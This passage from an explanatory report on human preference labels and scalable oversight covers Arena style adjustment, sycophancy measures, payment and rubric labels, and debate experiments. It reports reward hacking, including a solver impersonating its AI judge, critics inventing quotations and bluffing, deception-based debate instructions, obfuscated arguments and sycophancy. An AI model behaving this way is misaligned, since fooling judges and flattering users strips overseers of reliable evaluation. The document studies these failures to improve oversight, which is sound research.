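LMArena published more than 2,000 of the votes, which showed that the experimental Llama 4 model wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that this model fell from second to fifth when LMArena adjusted for style. The released version later entered at 32nd, but it was a different model, so that larger drop can't measure the effect of style. The Decoder also notes that score differences between models are often marginal.

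An audit in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found 27 private Meta models on the main Arena in the month before the Llama 4 release. Picking the one with the highest score would be best-of-N sampling applied to whole models. If all 27 were equally good and the winner kept the votes that got it selected, its score would be about two standard errors too high on average. The audit shows that Meta could have selected its entry this way, but not how it made the choice.

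### What an adjustment for style can remove

The Arena had introduced its adjustment in August 2024. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds style to the Bradley-Terry formula. With length as the only style feature, it becomes

P(A beats B) = σ( s_A − s_B + c · z ),

where s_A and s_B are the models' scores, z is the difference in length divided by the combined length and then normalised, and c is the effect of length on the vote. Dividing by the combined length makes 20 extra words matter more in a short answer than in a long one. The full version also counts headings, lists and bold text. The estimated effect was 0.249 for length and no more than 0.031 for any of the others. One unit of extra length therefore turns an even vote into 56% to 44%.

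The table shows how far some rankings moved, both overall and on a subset of harder prompts.

| Model | Overall rank | Rank on hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

Both small models fell a long way, which suggests that some of their votes had rewarded presentation. But the adjustment can take away credit that a model deserves. Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes and its answers are always one unit longer. The adjusted scores would predict that A wins only 54% of votes when the answers are equally long. If A's answers are longer because they show the working that makes them correct, part of the lost credit was for substance. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and calls for randomised trials to measure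 the effect of style.

The adjustment also can't remove the effect of anything it doesn't measure. In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added emojis and tone, as classified by a language model. The experimental Llama 4 model and Grok-3 dropped in rank, and Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some users ask a chatbot to insult them. Emojis had almost no effect once the analysis controlled for length, formatting and tone.

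None of these features measures whether an answer is true. For the Python question, the adjustment would discount answer 1's length and heading, but not its misleading example or the rater's belief that the code works. The adjustment also changes only the leaderboard, so a developer who trains on the raw votes will still reward whatever traits won those votes.

### Whether sycophancy has fallen

Published figures suggest that sycophancy fell substantially between GPT-4o and GPT-5. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists sycophancy scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the main GPT-5 model and 4 for the GPT-5 version that reasons before answering in its table *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*. A second table, *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*, gives preliminary results from live use, in which sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75%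 for paying users. It is encouraging that the two measures agree, but GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways, so the scores don't show whether a change in how OpenAI used thumbs ratings contributed to the improvement.

Other evaluators were less reassured about models of that period. *OpenAI findings*, a summary of a cross-developer evaluation, reports that the researchers remained "somewhat concerned" about misuse and sycophancy in every model they tested except OpenAI's o3. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was among the models that showed sycophancy.

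The GPT-5 figures are also old. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes new ChatGPT models that replaced GPT-5.5 Instant from 6 August 2026, and GPT-6 Astra followed in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports better results than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of how models handle emotional reliance in users under 18. Emotional reliance is related to sycophancy but differs from it, because a teenager can come to depend on a model that never agrees with a false belief. OpenAI built the test from difficult cases, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary use. OpenAI also warns that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable, because the graders and test questions change. A newer sycophancy score would therefore extend the GPT-5 comparison only if OpenAI ran the older models on the same test.

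## Experiments with labels that say more than which answer won

Chatbot Arena can adjust for an answer's length, which is easy to measure, but not for a voter's indifference or mistaken reasoning, which votes don't record. Researchers have therefore tried asking raters for more information, such as how much better an answer is, why it is better and how sure they are.

### What an improvement is worth

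Whitfill and Slocum, who proved that ordinal labels can't settle trade-offs between prompts, asked five raters, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, to rank two answers and state the most they would pay to get the better one. Their dataset has over 25,000 of these judgements, on prompts from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's public dataset. The raters reported anecdotally that naming a price made each item take 6–10% longer.

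Whitfill and Slocum then changed direct preference optimization to use the payment w. The ordinary loss only pushes the chosen answer ahead of the rejected one, but the new loss sets a target for the gap:

loss = ( r(x, better) − r(x, worse) − w )².

On held-out pairs, the model trained this way predicted payments with 55.92% less squared error than a model trained on ordinary labels. This may overstate the gain, because only the first model had learned to predict payments. If the second model's predictions and the payments both averaged zero and varied equally, but were unrelated, a model that predicted zero for every pair would have half the second model's error without having learned anything.

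A small test of model choice gives better evidence. Raters compared pairs of models that differed on only three prompts and chose the one they preferred overall. Training on their payments favoured a model they liked at least as much as the other in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training on their ordinary labels. The two methods favoured different models in 48 cases. Raters liked both models equally in 12 of these, preferred the one favoured by payments in 32, and preferred the one favoured by ordinary labels in 4. However, the same raters priced the answers and judged the models, so a false answer that fooled them would have counted as an improvement both times.

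In a simulation where each label gave the exact difference in reward between two answers, training on these labels produced 50% more reward than training on binary labels. The gains from real payments were smaller and less consistent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet classified the held-out pairs as differing in substance or in style.

| Measure | Ordinary labels | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer favoured, all held-out pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
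| Same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |
| TruthfulQA score | 33.3% | 33.7% |

Payments shifted training from style towards substance, as intended. But both methods scored little better than 50% on held-out pairs, and the score for repeating common falsehoods hardly changed. The results also depended on the penalty for distance from the base policy. With a weaker penalty, payments scored 65% on all held-out pairs and the other method 50%. With a stronger penalty, both scored 34%.

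The raters said what they would pay but didn't actually pay it. Whitfill and Slocum cite a meta-analysis which found that stated and real payments are not very different. However, there were only five raters, and they agreed only about 67% of the time on a small shared set. A single rater labeled each training item, so one person's mistakes on a given pair can't be averaged out.

Labelling software can also record signs of how strongly a rater prefers an answer, without asking the rater. *ResponseRank* (2025) learns preference strength from signals such as response time, and recovered it better than training on choices alone. A fast choice can mean that one answer was much better or that the rater didn't check. The paper proposes further tests of response time on simpler labelling tasks, and of the method in large-scale training of language models.

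### Separate scores for separate qualities

A price doesn't show which qualities the rater valued. If raters score qualities such as correctness and verbosity separately, a developer can later change how much each quality counts without collecting new labels. However, raters must then make several judgements per answer instead of one per pair.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, used human scores of this kind from HelpSteer2, a public dataset, to simulate an expert called Alice and a non-expert called Bob. Alice's overall score for an answer is

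1.04 · correctness + 0.46 · coherence + 0.47 · complexity − 0.33 · verbosity.

Bob uses the same four scores but weights them badly. He labels 8,218 pairs, while Alice has time for only 432. An influence function estimates how much each of Bob's labels raises or lowers the reward model's error on Alice's pairs. Adjusting Bob's weights to separate his helpful labels from his harmful ones raised his agreement with Alice by 15.8% and the reward model's accuracy by 2.2%. About 50 of Alice's labels were enough to guide him.

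The simulation assumes that Alice and Bob would give every answer the same scores and differ only in how they weight them. Min and colleagues acknowledge that real experts and non-experts may score answers differently. A correctness score can also partly reflect the rater's general impression of the answer. In the attention check by Hosking and colleagues, raters marked down answers to the wrong prompt for both self-contradiction and factual errors.

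The same technique can find suspicious labels in existing data. Min and colleagues built a reference set of 2,629 pairs in which the preferred answer was both helpful and short, then looked for labels in Anthropic's dataset that made a reward model worse at predicting the preferences in that set. Reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most harmful labels mistaken, compared with 13 of 100 random labels. A developer has to suspect a length bias before building such a set, but can then find examples of it without relabelling the whole dataset.

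### Reasons, critiques and rubrics

Raters can also explain their choices in writing. For *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026), three engineers reviewed 30 samples from each dataset and wrote detailed reasons for their preferences. A language model then merged these reasons into general criteria. Writing reasons takes far more work than clicking on the preferred answer, which helps explain why researchers often have a model infer the reasons instead.

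In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) used GPT-4o to infer the reasons behind 18,319 choices on Chatbot Arena. The inferred reasons included clarity in 48% of comparisons, thoroughness in 39% and accuracy in 29%. When 50 people saw some of these comparisons and chose from a list of possible reasons, they picked the inferred one more than 70% of the time. But they were explaining someone else's choice, so their agreement shows that the reason was plausible, not that the original voter had it.

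Even a sincere reason describes how an answer seemed to the rater. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that the reasons people gave in the PRISM dataset matched the qualities they perceived in the answers. But on average, their stated priorities had almost no relationship with text features meant to measure the same qualities. A rater's comment that "I chose this one because it's accurate" is good evidence that the rater thought the answer was accurate.

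A rubric turns reasons into a list of criteria that a judge, usually another AI model, marks as met or not met. The reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. For example, a rubric for the Python question might give a weight of 3 to keeping the list in order and 1 each to an explanation and a worked example. A judge that runs the code gives answer 1 a reward of 0.4 and answer 2 a reward of 0.6. A judge that accepts the explanation in answer 1 gives it 1.0. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that rubric marks determine which answer wins, but you can't tell which criteria an answer met just from knowing that it won.

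*Open Rubric System* (2026) reports that its rubric-based judgements match human preferences better than strong conventional reward models do, and *RightDiff* (2026) reports predicting human preferences more accurately than every open-source reward model on two standard benchmarks. According to *RubricBench* (2026), AI judges without rubrics often invent critiques to justify a biased verdict. But *C2* (2026) found that a reward model became less accurate when it used rubrics it had written itself. *C2* addressed this by building both helpful and misleading rubrics from binary labels and using them in training.

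A rubric derived from a preference label can also inherit the rater's mistake. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) generates five candidate rubrics for each labelled pair and checks whether they support the original choice. If the rater chose answer 1 for the Python question, a rubric that rewards worked examples would pass this check, while one that rewards keeping the list in order would fail if the checker applied it correctly. *RightDiff* trains its judge to find differences between answers that are consistent with separate reference evidence. This helps with a false answer only if that evidence exposes the error.

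A policy trained on rubrics can still exploit its reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a medical experiment in which AI judges with the rubric preferred the trained model to the base model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges of the same class without the rubric preferred the base model on 78.4%. Careless marking is an unlikely explanation, because strong judges had applied the rubric during training. The paper attributes the gap to qualities the rubric left out, such as precision, relevance and conciseness.

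*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes removing a random subset of rubric criteria at each training step, so the policy can't keep optimising the same list. The paper measures progress with a stronger AI judge, which it acknowledges is not ground truth. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing faults in the rubric before training starts. Neither method can add a criterion for an error that nobody involved in writing or repairing the rubric has recognised.

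### Recording doubt

A rater who isn't sure usually has to choose anyway. Suppose raters are right 95% of the time on half the pairs and 55% on the rest. A label carries about 0.19 bits of information if nobody knows which kind of pair it came from. If raters mark the pairs they find hard, which takes one extra click, the average nearly doubles to 0.36 bits. The gain disappears if raters are wrong on a quarter of the pairs and feel equally sure about all of them.

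Training can use such a mark as a weight. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each comparison a weight w between 0 and 1 and sets the probability of the reported label to

1/2 + (w − 1/2) · m,

where m is the model's probability for the reported preference minus its probability for the opposite one. At w = 1 this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability. At w = 1/2, the weight for a genuine tie, it is 50% whatever the rewards are, so the label has no effect on training.

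When several raters label the same pairs, their disagreements can reveal doubt that they don't report themselves. Huang, Zong and colleagues, in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, argue that training shouldn't treat a contested pair like a unanimous one. They estimate each rater's accuracy and the true preferences together, and drop pairs they predict are ties. This can identify a careless rater, but the estimates come from patterns of agreement. Suppose ten raters with 75% accuracy choose a false answer, and one with 99% accuracy chooses the true one. If their errors were independent, the odds would be about 600 to 1 in favour of the false answer. If the other raters repeatedly make the same kind of error, the careful rater will also look unreliable.

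*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a workshop paper, adjusts the Bradley-Terry model for how likely a rater's choices are to match their real values. This produced preference models that valued factual accuracy more in a setting where raters were likely to make mistakes. Lowering k on pairs that raters can't judge well is one such adjustment, but it treats their errors as random. If raters choose a polished wrong answer 73% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula still scores that answer higher, by 0.2 when k is 5 and by 1.0 when k is 1. Lowering k helps only if more reliable labels on other pairs can show the reward model what raters value.

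Another approach estimates how much people would disagree. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, had Llama 3 produce ten judgements of each pair, to stand in for ten people. The margin is 0 if the ten split evenly and 1 if they are unanimous, and a nine-to-one split gives 0.8. Training subtracts it inside the loss:

loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) − margin ).

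The reward model therefore has to score the chosen answer further above the rejected one when agreement is strong. On 106 test questions with several acceptable answers, the correlation with people's estimates of public preference rose from 0.57 to 0.63. On 44 questions with one correct answer, it stayed at 0.80.

The margin measures only how strongly the ten judgements agree, not which answer they favour. If a person chose a false answer and all ten judgements favoured the true one, the margin would be 1 and training would push the false answer further ahead. Comparing the answer the judgements favour with the one the person chose would instead flag the pair for review.

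### Asking about what earlier data left open

Developers can also choose better questions. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) study a robot that has learned a task from a person's demonstrations. Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee might keep the cup away from a laptop but pay little attention to its distance from people. The demonstrations then give little information about how far from people the cup should stay, or suggest the wrong preference.

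The method sorts the features of the task into well taught, poorly taught and irrelevant. It keeps what the robot learned about the well-taught features, makes no assumption about the poorly taught ones, and sets the irrelevant ones close to zero. The robot then shows the person two movements, chosen so that the person's answer should reduce the robot's uncertainty as much as possible. The movements usually differ in the poorly taught features, and a message can tell the person to focus on those features.

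In simulation, the better starting point beat the standard method by 13.0% on average after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after four questions in one of the 20 configurations. The messages helped early on when one feature was poorly taught, but the benefit then declined because people's answers no longer showed how to balance that feature against the others.

In a study with 12 people, the better starting point and the messages each significantly improved what the robot learned, and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects. Participants found questions with messages easier to answer, though one wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature. The study gave the robot a correct list of its poorly taught features. In practice, Merker and colleagues would have to estimate that list, and errors in it would carry over into the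 questions.

Targeted questions fill gaps in coverage, and the messages help with errors that a rater could see but might overlook. Anyone who looks can judge how close a cup is to a person. For the Python question, a note asking the rater to check the order might well prompt them to run the code, but whoever writes that note has to know that order is the problem. Comparing robot movements also doesn't test whether people can judge a claim they don't understand.

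### Whether prohibitions specify intent better

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that developers should ask "what is wrong with this answer?" instead of "which is better?" What makes an answer better depends on the user, the purpose and many interacting qualities, so no set of comparisons can fully describe it. Cheng considers errors separate and checkable, and a falsehood stays false in every context. Each new prohibition removes some bad answers without readmitting any, so enough prohibitions should leave only acceptable answers.

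Cheng's paper offers no new experiments but cites results that fit the argument. For example, a method that penalised wrong mathematical reasoning without rewarding correct reasoning matched standard reinforcement learning. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) also provides some support, reviewing a case of rubric-based training where answers became longer. Criteria that required something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, and longer answers met more of them. Meeting criteria that required something to be absent had no such link with length.

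The best objection is that someone still has to recognise the error. Software can penalise every wrong result on mathematics benchmarks because the answers are known, but a rater who can't see what is wrong with an answer can't prohibit it. Applying even a single rule, such as "Do not contradict established facts", means checking every claim in every answer.

Suppose 60% of a model's answers are sound, 20% are visibly wrong and 20% are persuasive but wrong. Perfectly enforcing a ban on the visible errors would leave 75% of answers sound and 25% persuasive but wrong. Accuracy would improve, but raters would miss all the remaining errors. The ban would still be better than preference labels from raters who liked the persuasive answers, because it would keep the ratio of sound answers to persuasive wrong ones at three to one, while those labels would lower it.

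Removing bad answers also doesn't guarantee a useful one, since a refusal can contain no false statements and still be unhelpful. Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone need positive preferences, and proposes prohibitions for safety, accuracy and consistency. That division makes sense for errors people can check, but it doesn't make accuracy easier to judge when they can't check it.

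### One false answer under richer labels

Suppose the rater who preferred answer 1 for the Python question had filled in every kind of label. The table compares this rater's entries with those of someone who ran the code on 3, 1, 3, 2. Both sets of entries are invented.

| Label | Rater who believed answer 1 | Rater who ran the code |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
| Payment | $3 to get answer 1 | $5 to get answer 2 |
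| Correctness out of 5 | 4 for answer 1, 3 for answer 2 | 1 for answer 1, 5 for answer 2 |
| Critique | "Clear, and the example shows that it works" | "Gives 1, 2, 3 instead of 3, 1, 2" |
| Errors to prohibit | None | Answer 1 loses the order |
| Confidence | 90% | 99% |

If three raters believe answer 1 works and the fourth runs the code and prefers answer 2, the payments average $1 in favour of answer 1. The fourth rater would have to offer more than $9 to reverse the result. Payments at least make this possible, whereas a three-to-one vote stays the same however much the fourth rater cares. But the other three base their offers on the belief that the code works, and they would offer more if they thought the choice mattered more.

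A developer who thinks that training rewards style too much might try a common fix, doubling the weight on correctness. With the first rater's separate scores, this backfires because it increases answer 1's lead.

The critique is more useful because it shows what the rater relied on. Someone who knows how Python sets work could see that the example proves nothing, since its numbers were already in ascending order. A reward model trained to predict the critique would learn only that worked examples are convincing.

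A confidence of 90% gives the mistaken label nearly full weight. The rater had seen an example that worked and had no reason to feel unsure. If they had realised they couldn't tell whether the code kept the order, they could have marked the pair as unsure, and the developer could have sent it to someone who would run the code.

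## Experiments that inform the judge before the choice

Other researchers keep the binary label but give the judge more information before the choice. If the judge then chooses correctly, the label format was not the main problem. This information is hard to obtain when the system being judged has more of it than anyone involved, so researchers usually propose getting it from another AI system or a second copy of the same one.

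### Debate and consultancy

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides which is correct. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in 2018, on the premise that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. A system defending answer 1 can keep showing lists that were already in ascending order. Its opponent needs to supply only one list that wasn't, and the judge can then run the code on it in seconds without having to think of the test.

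In consultancy, a single system argues for one answer, and in some versions the judge can ask it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in the judge's position. Researchers use consultancy as a baseline for debate, usually assigning the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it scores 50%. In open consultancy, the system defends its own answer, so a judge who always believes it scores as well as the system does, which makes this baseline much harder for debate to beat.

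A critic has to expose many errors before the labels change direction. The imaginary raters from the theory sections believed that polished answers were correct 80% of the time and plain ones 60%, when the true rates were 40% and 70%. Suppose a critic exposes a share d of the wrong answers of each kind, and the raters value those at 0 but trust the rest as before. On average they then value polished answers at 0.8 · (1 − 0.6d) and plain ones at 0.6 · (1 − 0.3d). Polished answers stay ahead until d reaches two-thirds. A critic that exposed half of all the errors would narrow the gap, but the raters would still favour polished answers, by 0.56 to 0.51.

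### Missing evidence and missing skill

In the early experiments, the debaters read a passage from QuALITY, the reading dataset that Wen and colleagues also used, and the judge saw only their arguments. Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate beat consultancy in this setting when the debaters were skilled people. Many of the judges' mistakes under consultancy happened because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

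Khan and colleagues, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), used language models as the debaters. Debates between stronger models made weaker judges more accurate, and choosing the debaters' most persuasive arguments improved accuracy further. Under consultancy, however, stronger models made judges less accurate, because judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, who defended the wrong answer half the time.

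*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weaker language models as judges and added tasks in mathematics, coding, logic and questions with images, where the judge could see the whole problem and lacked only skill. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned a side. Debate gave no consistent benefit over the judge answering alone unless the judge lacked information. Open debate also had no consistent overall advantage over open consultancy, because it helped when the stronger model was wrong but hurt when that model was right.

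Arnesen and colleagues (2024) went back to QuALITY and trained the debaters by having a model debate copies of itself and learn from the judge's verdicts. This made judges more accurate. The strongest baseline they tried was double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each answer but the two sides never reply to each other. This suggests that part of debate's benefit comes simply from the judge hearing both sides.

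### People who start out wrong

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports a larger test with human judges. The study recruited 507 people through Prolific for questions about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. Roughly half started with a false general belief about their topic, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed. Each participant chose between two specific statements, read an exchange and chose again. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of about 100 words each.

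| Procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question on a related statement | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains from ordinary debate and from both kinds of vote are statistically significant, and the other changes are not. But the debate group started ten points below the consultancy group, and people who had guessed again would also have moved back towards 50%. The two groups finished nine points apart, which could easily be chance, since the percentages imply about 92 people in one group and 80 in the other. The result is encouraging for debate, but it doesn't establish how much better debate is than hearing one side.

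The votes reuse individual answers, so they show what a developer could gain by collecting several verdicts on the same debate. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy (63.0% correct before the discussion, 62.2% after). Confidence helped predict accuracy. After a debate, 75% of judgements made with at least 85% confidence were correct, but these made up only 28% of the total. A developer could train on the confident verdicts and send the rest to an expert.

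Results for AI judges were less consistent. When the judges were not told what to believe beforehand, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of the small model Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Discussion among three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 also went badly, because outvoted judges changed their answer 25.8% of the time when they were right and only 17.7% of the time when they were wrong. Discussion improved the accuracy of seven-judge panels drawn from different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, perhaps because their members shared fewer errors.

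### When a critic is worth hearing

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for the mixed results with AI judges. In its version of debate, one model proposes a solution and another can agree or disagree, so neither has to defend an answer it would otherwise reject. The judge marks the solution correct or incorrect. The baseline is open consultancy, and the tasks are programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which have known solutions. The score is the average of the judge's accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on incorrect ones.

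| Task | Debater | Judge | Change in score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In the two pairings with no gain, the critic was no better than the judge at this. The judges in those pairings also checked much less once the critic had commented, and summarised its objection as if it were testimony. Elasky and colleagues stress that five pairings can only suggest such a rule. The gain in the first pairing also fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

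Where the critic helped, judges' approval rate for wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected correct solutions about as often as before. Reducing mistaken approvals matters because approving a wrong answer trains the model to produce more like it.

Rebuttals made no measurable difference. One critique gave nearly all the benefit, so the method requires much less work and resembles earlier research on model-written critiques. Such critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries (Saunders and colleagues, 2022) and code (McAleese and colleagues, 2024). The judge reads these critiques as evidence before choosing, unlike the critiques in the previous section, which raters wrote afterwards as labels. The critics in these studies sometimes invented problems. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models write better critiques but produce answers that are harder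 to criticise, so it isn't clear whether critics will still be able to find the flaws as models grow.

The way an objection is presented can also affect an AI judge's choice. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) paired conflicting answers that eight language models had given to multiple-choice questions. A model was more likely to give up its own answer when a user raised the other one as a follow-up than when it saw both side by side. Models also yielded more often to detailed reasoning, even when its conclusion was wrong. Developers who use an AI judge should therefore show it both cases at once rather than let one side argue with it in a chat.

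### Training against an opponent

Most of these studies test the judge on arguments from models that were not trained against that judge. Such training is a harder test because it rewards the model for exploiting the judge's errors. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI model gives the verdicts. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard mathematics problems, using the smaller Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The developers had the correct answers but, in the main runs, used them only to measure the results.

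In the baseline, the judge read only the solution and voted eight times on whether its final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In debate, the same policy also learned to play a critic that argued against the solution before the judge voted. The critic's reward was the share of votes against the solution.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
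|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after hearing a critic | 74.7% |
| Automatic comparison with the correct answer | 77.3% |

At peak accuracy, the critic closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the automatic check, a gain of two points. With the judge alone, the reward kept rising after the peak while accuracy fell. The solver learned to write comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer who can't measure accuracy doesn't know when to stop training, so this stability matters more than the two-point gain.

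The team also tried showing the judge two solutions and asking which was better, as in an ordinary preference label. The solver learned to exploit these comparisons faster than it learned to exploit single verdicts, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. The judge was the same model in both cases, so the format itself had some effect. Both formats were worse than a single verdict made with a critic's help.

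An opponent can exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also keep a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic bluffed, invented quotations from the solution and wrote in capitals. Letting the solver reply offset much of the damage. Kenton and colleagues also rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict, whether for or against the solution, and it learned this only slowly. Another critic, rewarded for classifying solutions itself, learned to do so accurately, which suggests that a model can be able to identify the right verdict and still fail to convince the judge of it.

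In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), the solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues think the two experiments' results differed because the model in the Wells study had nearly mastered that study's easier problems before training, which led the researchers to restrict its reasoning. Kenton and colleagues also say that a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it. So far, the evidence that debate still works when the models are trained comes from mathematics, where someone can check the steps that the critic objects to.

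### Persuasion that an opponent can answer

Rewarding persuasion can help a model reason if an opponent can reply. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) evolved debating instructions over 20 generations, keeping the better half each time and having a model write variations on them. The debaters could read a QuALITY passage that the judge could not see. The researchers rated one set of instructions on winning debates, regardless of which side was true. They used the other set in pairs and rated it on whether the judge reached the correct answer.

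The main measure was how much worse the instructions did on new questions than on the ones used to select them. Instructions selected for persuasion had a smaller drop than those selected for truth in 10 of 12 combinations of model size and number of questions. The largest difference, 13.9 percentage points, came from the smallest model with three training questions. With 100 questions, the difference was 0.6 points in favour of persuasion for the smallest model, 1.6 in favour of truth for the middle one and 3.2 in favour of persuasion for the largest. The benefit therefore appears mainly with very little data, when rewarding correct answers makes them easy to memorise.

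Instructions that won more debates also tended to make the judge more accurate, with a correlation of 0.89 in one setting. That figure includes deliberately bad instructions, which would strengthen any such correlation. In one run, instructions based on deception overtook those based on logic in the last two generations. Reedi and colleagues warn that rewarding persuasion alone can encourage deception. Still, unlike the Old Bailey prosecutor that learned to invent evidence, a debater who invents a quotation faces an opponent who has read the passage and can contradict it.

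### Flaws that no one can locate

An opponent who has read the passage can point to the line that contradicts a quotation, but in some false arguments the opponent can't locate the error. Suppose a system supports a false claim with a hundred plausible steps, one of which is wrong, and its opponent can tell that the conclusion is wrong but not which step fails. A judge with time to check five steps has a 5% chance of finding the error. To the judge, an honest opponent who says "it's in there somewhere" sounds much like a dishonest one objecting to a sound argument. Researchers call these obfuscated arguments, and they undermine the premise that it is easier to refute a lie than to tell one.

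Brown-Cohen and colleagues replied in 2025 with prover-estimator debate. One system, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true and no longer has to identify the faulty one. If it gives each of the hundred steps a 99% chance and treats their errors as independent, the whole argument has only about a 37% chance of being sound, which casts serious doubt on the conclusion.

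This result is theoretical, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes it as an analysis of the conditions under which such protocols remain sound. It does not establish whether real arguments meet those conditions. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) argues that a gap in verification remains, and proposes that the two systems cooperate to reduce their disagreement to a few simple points that a weak judge can check. That would suit the hundred-step argument if the disagreement came down to a few checkable steps, but nobody could say which steps those were.

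The mathematics experiment had a similar problem. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a flawed step doesn't prove the answer wrong. After spotting a flaw, the judge might still have to work out the answer unaided.

### Help from the system being judged

A less demanding approach is to let people question the system directly. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, found that people chatting with an unreliable assistant did substantially better than either the people or the assistant alone. But Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, people who talked to the assistant for more than one turn were less likely to be right. Much of the gain could have come from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the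 assistant's answers to the rest, a strategy that works only while people know things the model doesn't.

Their first study therefore used questions that participants were unlikely to know, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each of 192 people answered four questions with two options each, talked to a language model and answered again. They knew that the model was right most of the time but not always, and its initial guess was correct on exactly three of the four. Half of them first read an argument from the model for each option. (The paper names GPT-3.5 as the model people talked to, but GPT-4 as the one with the 75% accuracy.)

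Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% after it. They would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's guess. Reading both arguments made no significant difference overall, but it made people more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that last comparison.

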